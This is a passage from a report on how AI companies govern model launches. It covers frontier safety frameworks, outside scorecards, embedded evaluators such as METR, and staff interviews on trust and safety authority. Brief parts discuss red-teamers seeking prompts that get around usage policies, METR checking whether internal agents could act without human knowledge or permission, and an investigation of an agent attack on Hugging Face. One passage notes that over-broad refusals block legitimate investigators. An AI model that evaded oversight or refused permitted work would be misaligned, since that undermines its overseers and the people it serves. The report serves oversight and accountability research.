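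Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the same magazine that he feared danger could now rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. His objection matters especially for staff who review launches, because with a fixed threshold they know in advance when they are entitled to demand a stop. A Risk Report may contain better information, but if the chief executive reads it and finds the risk acceptable, a reviewer who disagrees can't point to a broken rule. The condition about competitors is also hard for outsiders to check, because they can see only the models that rivals have released.

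Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek news site that draws on TechCrunch. The delay shows that Anthropic can still choose to slow down after dropping the promise. But without a stated trigger, staff and customers cannot predict the next delay or complain that one should have happened.

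Frontier companies propose to address competitive pressure with a common standard. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the main measure it suggests, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between laboratories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. If this works, a company could withhold a model without losing the market to a rival that had skipped the same tests.

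### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early frameworks and finds that they share a basic design. Companies test for dangerous abilities during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting if their safeguards are too weak. The policies are less firm on accountability. Companies say they intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which falls short of giving anyone the power to stop a launch.

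Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a model may be approaching one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan, according to the policy text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The policy's examples are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Approving the plan gives these bodies more than an advisory role, but the policy joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear which council would make the final decision if they disagreed, or whether a reviewer could take an objection from one to another. Google publishes model cards with its releases and reports some of the results in them.

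Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Staff recommend whether to deploy a model, and executive officers or their delegates decide. Employees can raise concerns through the company's ordinary reporting channels, which protect them from retaliation, but raising a concern does not suspend the launch. The company says it will publish a model's risk classification, taking care with details that could help an attacker.

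Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month sets two main risk thresholds, high and critical, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. The company stops developing a model at critical risk, and does not release one at high risk until it has reduced the danger. A leadership team makes the decision after reviewers from several fields have examined the remaining risk. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This is a high bar for finding a model dangerous, because the model may pass if another tool already offers the same help. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

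xAI, the developer of Grok, chose numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it aimed for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and it assigned risks to named owners within the company. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". This one may still be too generous, since a patient attacker can ask the same thing in 20 different ways.

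These accounts of Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 texts. Companies can revise those texts, so anyone assessing a launch needs the version in force on that day.

### Everyday harms and the second track

A product like the photo editor from earlier sections can fall outside the first track entirely. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A fake nude of a classmate is plausible and immediate, and its effects may be impossible to undo. But it fails the severity test because it does not kill thousands of people. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many lesser harms, but neither of its frameworks specifies who must approve an image feature because of them.

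OpenAI has also moved persuasion from the first track to the second. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked it, but in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its public rules on how its models should behave), limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the old Critical threshold described an ability so extreme that society could hardly respond to it, and that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. The move weakened accountability, because persuasion lost its threshold and its place in the advisory group's reviews. The EU code has since brought part of it back as "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI's method for assessing it remains unfinished.

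OpenAI is fairly open about its rules and its work after launch. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company updated its Model Spec in October 2026 and admitted that its current models do not yet fully follow it. In a submission published in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI says it detects misuse with classifiers, rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. It says it uses what it learns to improve its defences. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report, new protections for teenagers and a report on deceptive "false front" operations, all from October 2026.

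Much less is public about the decision to launch. After withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, which is its clearest public statement of a gate on the second track. It does not seem to have said who in trust and safety can block a release, what score on a self-harm or fraud test would do so, or how often anyone has blocked one.

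Anthropic discloses more about how its Safeguards team works before a launch. The team tests each new model against the usage policy on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm, using plain violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety also try to find prompts that get around the policy. The team compares possible physical, psychological, economic and social harms, as well as harms to people's autonomy. Romance fraud would clearly count. Anthropic has not published a pass mark for these tests or a rule on who decides when the Safeguards team and a product manager disagree.

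Google comes closer to disclosing a standard. In its 2025 model cards for Gemini, it says the models met "launch thresholds" for child safety set by expert teams, which implies that it would have to delay a model that failed. Google does not give the thresholds, so the public can't tell how strict they are.

Microsoft says its Responsible AI Standard requires an impact assessment for AI systems and requires teams to report "sensitive uses" to a central office. These include any use that could cause physical or psychological injury, which could cover a photo editor that makes fake nudes, whether or not it runs on a frontier model. The reporting process depends on teams recognising that their own products are sensitive.

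Meta and xAI publish rules on what people may do with their assistants. Neither appears to have said publicly who must approve a new image feature, what evidence approval requires, or whether trust and safety staff can delay it. The European and British investigations of Grok may eventually show whether anyone assessed its image functions before xAI released them.

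## What outside assessors find

The documents that AI companies publish don't show who can stop a launch or whether anyone ever has. To find out, some outside assessors score these documents against a list of questions, while others work inside a company for a time, where they can read internal reports and interview staff. Scoring takes little work and covers many companies at once. Inside access can show whether a company does what it has written down, but few companies have allowed it, and those that have influence what the public learns.

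### Four sets of scores

The broadest scoring exercise is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and policy experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about how they build their main models and how people use them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept promises they began making in 2023. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with risk management in other safety-critical industries.

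| Assessment | Companies | Rubric | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 indicators in six domains | Highest grade C+, three companies fail |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | 100 indicators | Average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |
| White House commitments, evidence to the end of 2024 | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average of 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83.3% (OpenAI) |
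| Frontier safety frameworks, December 2025 | 12 | 65 criteria | Scores from 8% to 35% |

Seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and mark AI-generated content. They also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Outside assessors scored the companies lowest on protecting weights, with an average of 17 per cent and zero for 11 of the 16.

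Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company sets a numerical limit on the risk it will tolerate or says which AI capabilities would make it pause development. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would still score only 52 per cent. The low scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard that no company had yet tried to meet in full.

The Future of Life Institute's grades changed little at the top between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026:

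| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score) | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- | F |
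| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI dropped a grade, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to explain by rounding.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for understanding how companies make launch decisions. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

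### Late and missing reports

A company can publish system cards regularly and still leave people without one when they need it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but it didn't publish a model card, a short one, until 16 April. Google explained the delay by saying the first version was experimental. Someone deciding in early April whether to use the model for medical questions still had no model card to consult.

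OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

The wording of the White House commitments gave OpenAI some support. The July 2023 version, which OpenAI signed, covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. For companies that signed that September, the commitments covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a cheaper or faster model to millions of people without having to publish a report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to exclude because Google presented it as its most intelligent model.

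California's SB 53 has since required developers to publish a report by launch day for models above its computing threshold, and calling a public release experimental would probably not exempt them. Outsiders could not tell from the model card's late publication whether Google had finished its safety tests well before 25 March or was still running some of them while the public used the model.

The scores rarely reflect whether a report was late either. None of the 30 White House indicators covers when a report appeared, so a company could earn full marks for public reporting even if it always published its cards a month late.

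### Why the scores mostly measure disclosure

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies that had done nothing and to companies that had done the work without publishing any evidence. They used only material from the companies themselves, not leaks or press reports. This was fair in one sense, because every company could raise its score by publishing more, but a company could do that without making anything safer. Companies also have good reason to keep some things secret, since explaining exactly how they guard their model weights would help thieves. This may account for some of the low scores on the promise to protect those weights.

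One of the 30 indicators is whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company could earn the point with a public document that met the researchers' criteria. Such a document can describe the team's work at length without showing whether the team has ever delayed a launch.

The transparency index is also limited by design, because an assessor can confirm that a developer answered a question but not that the answer is complete. One question in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's entry in the December 2025 edition, is how the developer obtains its training data. The answer, taken from a system card, lists public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and material that Anthropic generated itself. An assessor would need to see the data to know whether that list is complete.

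IBM scored 95 in that edition, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the big frontier companies scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that the big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. The average has dropped since 2024 partly because the researchers added new questions and new companies.

The Safety Index assesses somewhat more than disclosure. It includes the results of public safety benchmarks, and its reviewers consider how companies handled serious incidents. It also relies on a survey, and the five of nine companies that responded received the highest overall grades. Careful companies may be more willing to respond, but responding also gives the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. The 37 indicators include taking part in the survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though such an endorsement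 is little evidence of whether a product is ready for release.

### How weights change the ranking

An overall score depends on how much weight each question gets. The Safety Index puts Meta fourth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But on current harms, the domain closest to trust and safety work, both Chinese companies got a C- and Meta got a D-. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might reasonably rank both above Meta. Even the current harms grade is only a rough guide for that parent, because the domain covers military use and privacy as well as benchmark results.

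Reviewers each chose how much weight to give the indicators within each domain, which let them discount an indicator that means little for a particular company. This also makes the grades harder to reproduce, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

The White House scores seem to count all 30 indicators equally, since OpenAI's 83.3 per cent is exactly 25 out of 30. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so a company that kept only its promise on reporting would score more than twice as many points as one that kept only its promise on weight security. If each of the eight promises counted equally, the two companies would tie. The difference comes from how many separate duties the drafters happened to write into each promise, not from a decision that reporting matters more.

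For these reasons, a buyer or regulator would do better to look up the one indicator they care about than to compare companies' total scores. Totals are more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as the questions stay the same.

### Testers who see the model but not the company

Many outside testers get access to a model before launch but learn little about the company that built it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says these evaluators often have too little model access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

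METR (2026) gave an unusually clear account of the terms under which it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. It had access through Anthropic's API for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR assessed how much the model might speed up AI research, but did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

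Customers who read in a system card that outsiders tested a model might greatly overestimate what the testing involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a way to make such claims comparable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, now leads a non-profit that promotes independent audits. The paper defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards.

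Brundage and colleagues set out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine one system for a limited time and still take much of what the company tells them on trust. This is close to the best current practice. At higher levels, auditors see more internal information and look at the organisation as a whole, so they rely less on trust. Level 4 calls for continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. That might be strong enough for one country to rely on it in a treaty with another.

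They recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. This is sensible, because nobody yet knows how to carry out the highest level. The levels do not set a standard for how safe a company's product must be, so an auditor could establish with great confidence that a company had accepted a large risk.

### Anthropic's three tiers

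Anthropic introduced tiers of its own in October 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it wanted the public to be able to hold it to account but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the evidence instead and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms:

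| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public | Nobody named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

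METR has six people in the third tier. They have desks in Anthropic's offices, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of the staff who assess risk. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require narrowly defined redactions in findings about risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the missing information. Readers would then know there is a dispute and roughly what it concerns, but they could not judge who is right.

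SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights to publish after this review.

The arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is less settled. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The details of access and reporting were still under discussion when it was published.

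Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. Anthropic said that, under an earlier agreement, about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and the two companies would sell services together. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one partner, but a critical report on Claude could still hurt its sales. Faculty may still do careful technical work, but its tests would be easier to trust if another group could repeat them.

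This access is mainly for assessing catastrophic risk. METR's team has no customer data, so it cannot read real conversations to see how often fraudsters get past the filters. Privacy is a good reason to withhold this data, but withholding it leaves the daily work of Anthropic's Safeguards team largely unexamined. An evaluator could learn much of what it needs from a sample of confirmed abuse cases with the names removed.

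### What METR has reported from inside

In November 2026, METR published two reports on Anthropic, based on work that began before the October arrangement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes that work as separate from the embedded evaluators in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reports are therefore good evidence of what deep access can reveal, but not of how well the October terms work.

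METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw data on training and computing and results from unreleased models, and they interviewed employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

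Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 times on the company's benchmark index because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three such models from the previous six months, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Someone scoring the system card could have credited Anthropic for disclosing an estimate, but could not have known about the newer results.

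In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company. The interviews were useful partly because they showed METR these problems.

The second report bears more directly on release decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold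 for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders can only make this kind of objection if they know what the company knows. METR also published its view of the July models late, on 5 November, after Anthropic had released several newer ones. The test of Opus 5.5 was on time for the launch, but METR had only ten days and one way to access the model. A company could reduce both problems by letting evaluators who already work inside it write a short opinion before each major release, based on what they have learned over the preceding months.

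Earlier reviews had some effect on what Anthropic published. In 2025, METR read an unredacted report on the danger of sabotage by Anthropic's models and a draft review of it by one of the company's own teams. In May 2026, METR (2026) issued an original and an updated review of the February Risk Report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the update described. A corrected report is a modest result, but a useful one if the board relies on it to decide what is safe.

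### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. It also plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced a resident team like METR's at Anthropic, but it has allowed outsiders in for shorter, narrower tasks.

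In the best-documented case, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits over six days, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report. They noticed gaps in the records of the agents' activity, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit. An assessor who relied on the first set would have drawn conclusions from incomplete data, perhaps without knowing it. The researchers praised the access they eventually had.

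### What an assessor can verify only from inside

The photo editor from earlier sections shows the difference between the two designs. An assessor might ask five questions about its launch:

| Question | What published documents reveal | What inside access can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test it for fake nudes before launch? | The company's statement that it did, often without a date | Dated logs of the tests |
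| Which tests did it fail? | The failures that the company chose to report | Raw results, including those from earlier versions |
| Did a reviewer object? | Usually nothing | The decision record, and the reviewer's own account |
| Who approved the launch? | A general policy on who approves launches | The approval itself, with its date and conditions |
| Do the filters stop real abusers? | The company's own figures | How the company calculated the figures, and abuse cases if it allows access |

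Inside access is most valuable for the middle three rows. A company has little reason to publish failed tests or staff objections, and an assessor who sees only published documents cannot score something that nobody outside the company knows exists. An evaluator with the decision record could find that the fraud investigator's objection went unanswered for 60 days, or that someone signed the approval after the launch.

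Assessors with inside access can also examine models that have no system card because the public cannot use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals rather than follow public releases, which suits a danger that can begin before release.

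An evaluator still depends on what the company kept and what it hands over. If the product manager settled a question in conversation and nobody wrote it down, the evaluator has only people's memories to go on. Private interviews help, because an internal reviewer may mention a meeting that left no record. METR has asked developers to permit such interviews, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access. None of this would reveal whether the company's tests were hard enough, which takes judgement about the product.

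### The company's hold over its assessors

A company that invites outside evaluators usually chooses them, and decides what they see and whether they come back. It may also pay for their work. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, since it says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its test of Opus 5.5 was unpaid. But it cannot do its work without access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after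 future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and the disclosure is direct evidence that the pressure Chowdhury describes is real, even for an evaluator that a company does not pay.

The sharpest disputes have been over what evaluators can publish. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, weeks after both companies publicly endorsed the independence of evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings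 and be protected from retaliation.

Even the most open arrangement so far involved heavy redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

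His argument has some force. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing methods that make it faster could make things worse. The companies also have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Yet the same reasoning would let a company hide almost any embarrassing fact about its research methods, and readers can't tell whether a removed detail was dangerous or just embarrassing.

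A regulator bound by confidentiality, or a second evaluator that the company did not choose, could read the unredacted report and confirm that the hidden evidence supports the published conclusions. A regulator could also choose the evaluator from an approved list and pay it from a fee on all developers, which would address most of the concerns about how evaluators are paid and chosen. No law described so far does this. Illinois, which requires audits, comes closest, but the state will receive only the redacted report.

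### How much six people can cover

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because big banks have teams of examiners and decades of procedure. He expects that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would still leave something unread. He would still rather have them than not, and regards the arrangement as a pilot.

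John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the same news as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both men work in an industry that sells outside testing, so neither is a neutral judge of how much of it a company needs.

Krell is right that six people cannot read everything, but auditors in other fields rely on samples. A small team can learn a lot about whether a company's release gates work by following a few launches from the first proposal to the decision, as long as the team picks the launches. If Anthropic picks them, the team will probably see the careful ones. Choosing launches at random would help more than adding a seventh member, because product managers would not know which launches the team would examine, so they would have a reason to keep proper records for all of them.

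Sampling works less well for rare dangers. If one release in a hundred skipped its safety review, a team that examined ten at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. For the most dangerous models, the evaluators would need to examine every release. Six people might manage that if someone else examined the ordinary features, but so far no outside group with comparable access has done so at any large AI company.

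## What staff report about working inside companies

Since at least 2019, researchers have interviewed company staff, who can describe disputes that never reached a company's decision records. The interviews are fairly good evidence of how a company can employ harm-prevention specialists and still launch without their advice, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Whom the researchers spoke to

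For the most recent of the three main studies, which is about trust and safety, Kelley and colleagues held workshops on five kinds of harm with experts from companies, civil society and universities. The two older studies are about responsible AI staff, who might test whether a model works worse for some groups of people. Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked such staff what helped and hindered them (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020). Ali, Christin and colleagues spoke to a similar group, some of whom belonged to trust and safety teams (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023).

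| Study | Period | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 people from 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States | Interviews, mostly of 60 to 90 minutes, and a later workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | Around 2022 | 25 people, four of whom did not specialise in responsible AI | Interviews of 30 to 70 minutes, and about 40 hours at talks and conferences |
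| Kelley and colleagues | March 2024 to January 2025 | 43 experts from 15 countries | Five workshops of six hours each |

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers advised against taking part. How this skews the results is unclear, because frustrated employees may be keener to talk, but the people with the most serious stories may be the most afraid of breaking an agreement. Rakova and colleagues found participants through other participants, who may have recommended people with similar views.

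None of the studies identifies anyone from a laboratory that builds frontier models. The companies in Ali's study had about 6,000 employees or more, which leaves out the small AI laboratories of the time. The studies also did not measure whether companies that listened to these staff released safer products. Participants' recommendations are therefore informed opinion, from people who would gain influence if companies followed them.

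### Too much work for the people available

Kelley and colleagues studied how generative AI is changing attacks and defences, not launch decisions, but their workshops suggest that many teams have little time for product planning. One child-safety expert said that the volume of reports and material to assess sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stagnated. The expert may have worked for a hotline rather than a company, but a company team with the same backlog would struggle to send anyone to a planning meeting.

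An expert on hate and harassment feared that executives would make the shortage worse. Once software handles the obvious cases at low cost, human moderators spend their time on coded or ambiguous messages. An executive comparing costs may not see why those messages need a person, and may lay off the moderators.

In Rakova's older interviews, more than half of the participants worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 of the 26 did the work in addition to their official jobs. Those volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in their performance evaluations.

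Kelley and colleagues argue that trust and safety experts should help write the tests for new models because they know the coded language that abusers use. They can also spot safeguards that are too broad. A model that avoids every topic related to children will refuse some requests from abusers, but it will also refuse to help investigators, who may then turn to less secure models whose weights anyone can download.

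The child safety experts expected generative AI to overwhelm systems that rely on recognising known images. The elections experts expected a smaller change in their field, since they already faced more false claims than they could handle. A company that sends the same reviewer to every planning meeting could therefore badly misjudge a product. It would want someone from child safety to review an image generator, and someone who has worked on elections to review a tool that writes political messages.

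Four of the five authors worked for Google and the workshops took place in its offices, so participants may have been careful in what they said about the company. The last exercise asked them to write an optimistic story about AI preventing harm. The researchers acknowledge that the study's design may have influenced the discussion, so the hopeful comments are somewhat weaker evidence than the complaints.

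### A place in planning

Product teams often consulted Ali's interviewees only after engineers had trained a model and were about to deploy it. An objection at that point threatened the launch date, and sometimes there was no time left to act on it. The interviewees had better experiences when they joined while the team was still working out its idea, because they could still influence the design. One of them, Gabriel (the study uses pseudonyms), thought early engagement would remove most of the anger that reviewers face.

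Early involvement also lets trust and safety teams argue against using AI in a feature at all. Several interviewees described problems for which leaving AI out was the right solution. A product team can accept that more easily before it has spent months on the work.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed Siva, a director at a large company who oversaw many automated products and had never consulted the company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing everything and that the company already reviewed its launches. He thought problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

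Siva was right that a small team cannot examine every product, but managers who see nothing wrong with their products will not ask for a review. Most of Rakova's participants hoped their organisations would eventually require a review and a report before releasing new features. A few organisations already had regular reviews in 2019 and often divided the work among several teams.

### Authority to delay

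Consulting specialists early does not help much if the product manager can ignore their advice. In Ali's study, product managers controlled the schedule and most of the resources. A specialist who found a problem in the training data might need new data, or people to relabel the old data, and often had to persuade the product team to pay for it from its own budget. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch.

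Without authority, staff rely on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out who had the most influence in a product team before he presented his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. That appeal may work well for problems customers would notice, but it is less convincing when the person at risk is not a customer, such as the victim of a fake nude image.

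Relying on persuasion can also mean that the teams most likely to overlook a danger get the least review. Ali's interviewees worked closely with product teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed.

Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure shows that this is common, but it does not measure how often companies ignore advice, because an auditor with one such recommendation counts the same as an auditor with twenty. Some of the recommendations may also have been poor.

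Rakova and colleagues later presented 13 groups at a machine learning conference with a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled. This goes further than a veto that can be appealed to the chief executive. The participants had chosen to attend an event on responsible AI, and they did not have to run a company under the rules they proposed. So many vetoes might also make it hard for a company to launch harmless products.

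Newer accounts suggest the problem remains. The trust and safety professionals in Shulruff and Menking's 2026 study also described having responsibility without much autonomy. *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC article carried by NBC Los Angeles, draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, some of whom had worked at the leading companies. They described ever tighter development schedules and said new products took priority over research and safety checks. Neither source shows how often reviewers asked for a delay and didn't get one.

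### Measures that reward prevention

Technology companies often judge their teams by a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, that do not capture prevented harm. Dave said that however much people wanted to do a good job, their quarterly goals would get in the way. Someone told him early on that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the company's main metrics.

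James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow down some activity on the platform to reduce harm, but the company set a high standard of proof. The team had to show that doing nothing would cost more money than slowing things down. That meant predicting the future, and James saw no evidence strong enough during his internship. Whenever data was lacking, the company would keep the existing design, because it required proof of harm before changing it.

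Most of Rakova's participants said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work. Those in product teams had to describe that effect in terms of clicks or lost customers. Some argued, as Vykhrest does, that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards, but found the saving hard to demonstrate. Others thought a misleading measure was more dangerous than none. For example, a team that earns credit for each hazard it finds has a reason to report many trivial ones.

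Trust and safety staff may have an easier time here than people who work on fairness. When engineers asked one of Ali's interviewees whether a model needed to score 80 or 85 per cent on fairness, there was often no clear answer. A fraud team can at least count confirmed cases after a launch and compare them with the limit in the decision record. If the product manager's bonus depended partly on staying within that limit, the manager would have a reason to invite the fraud team to the first meeting. OpenAI's plan to include safety in the performance reviews of managers who run training relies on a similar incentive.

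### Support from leadership

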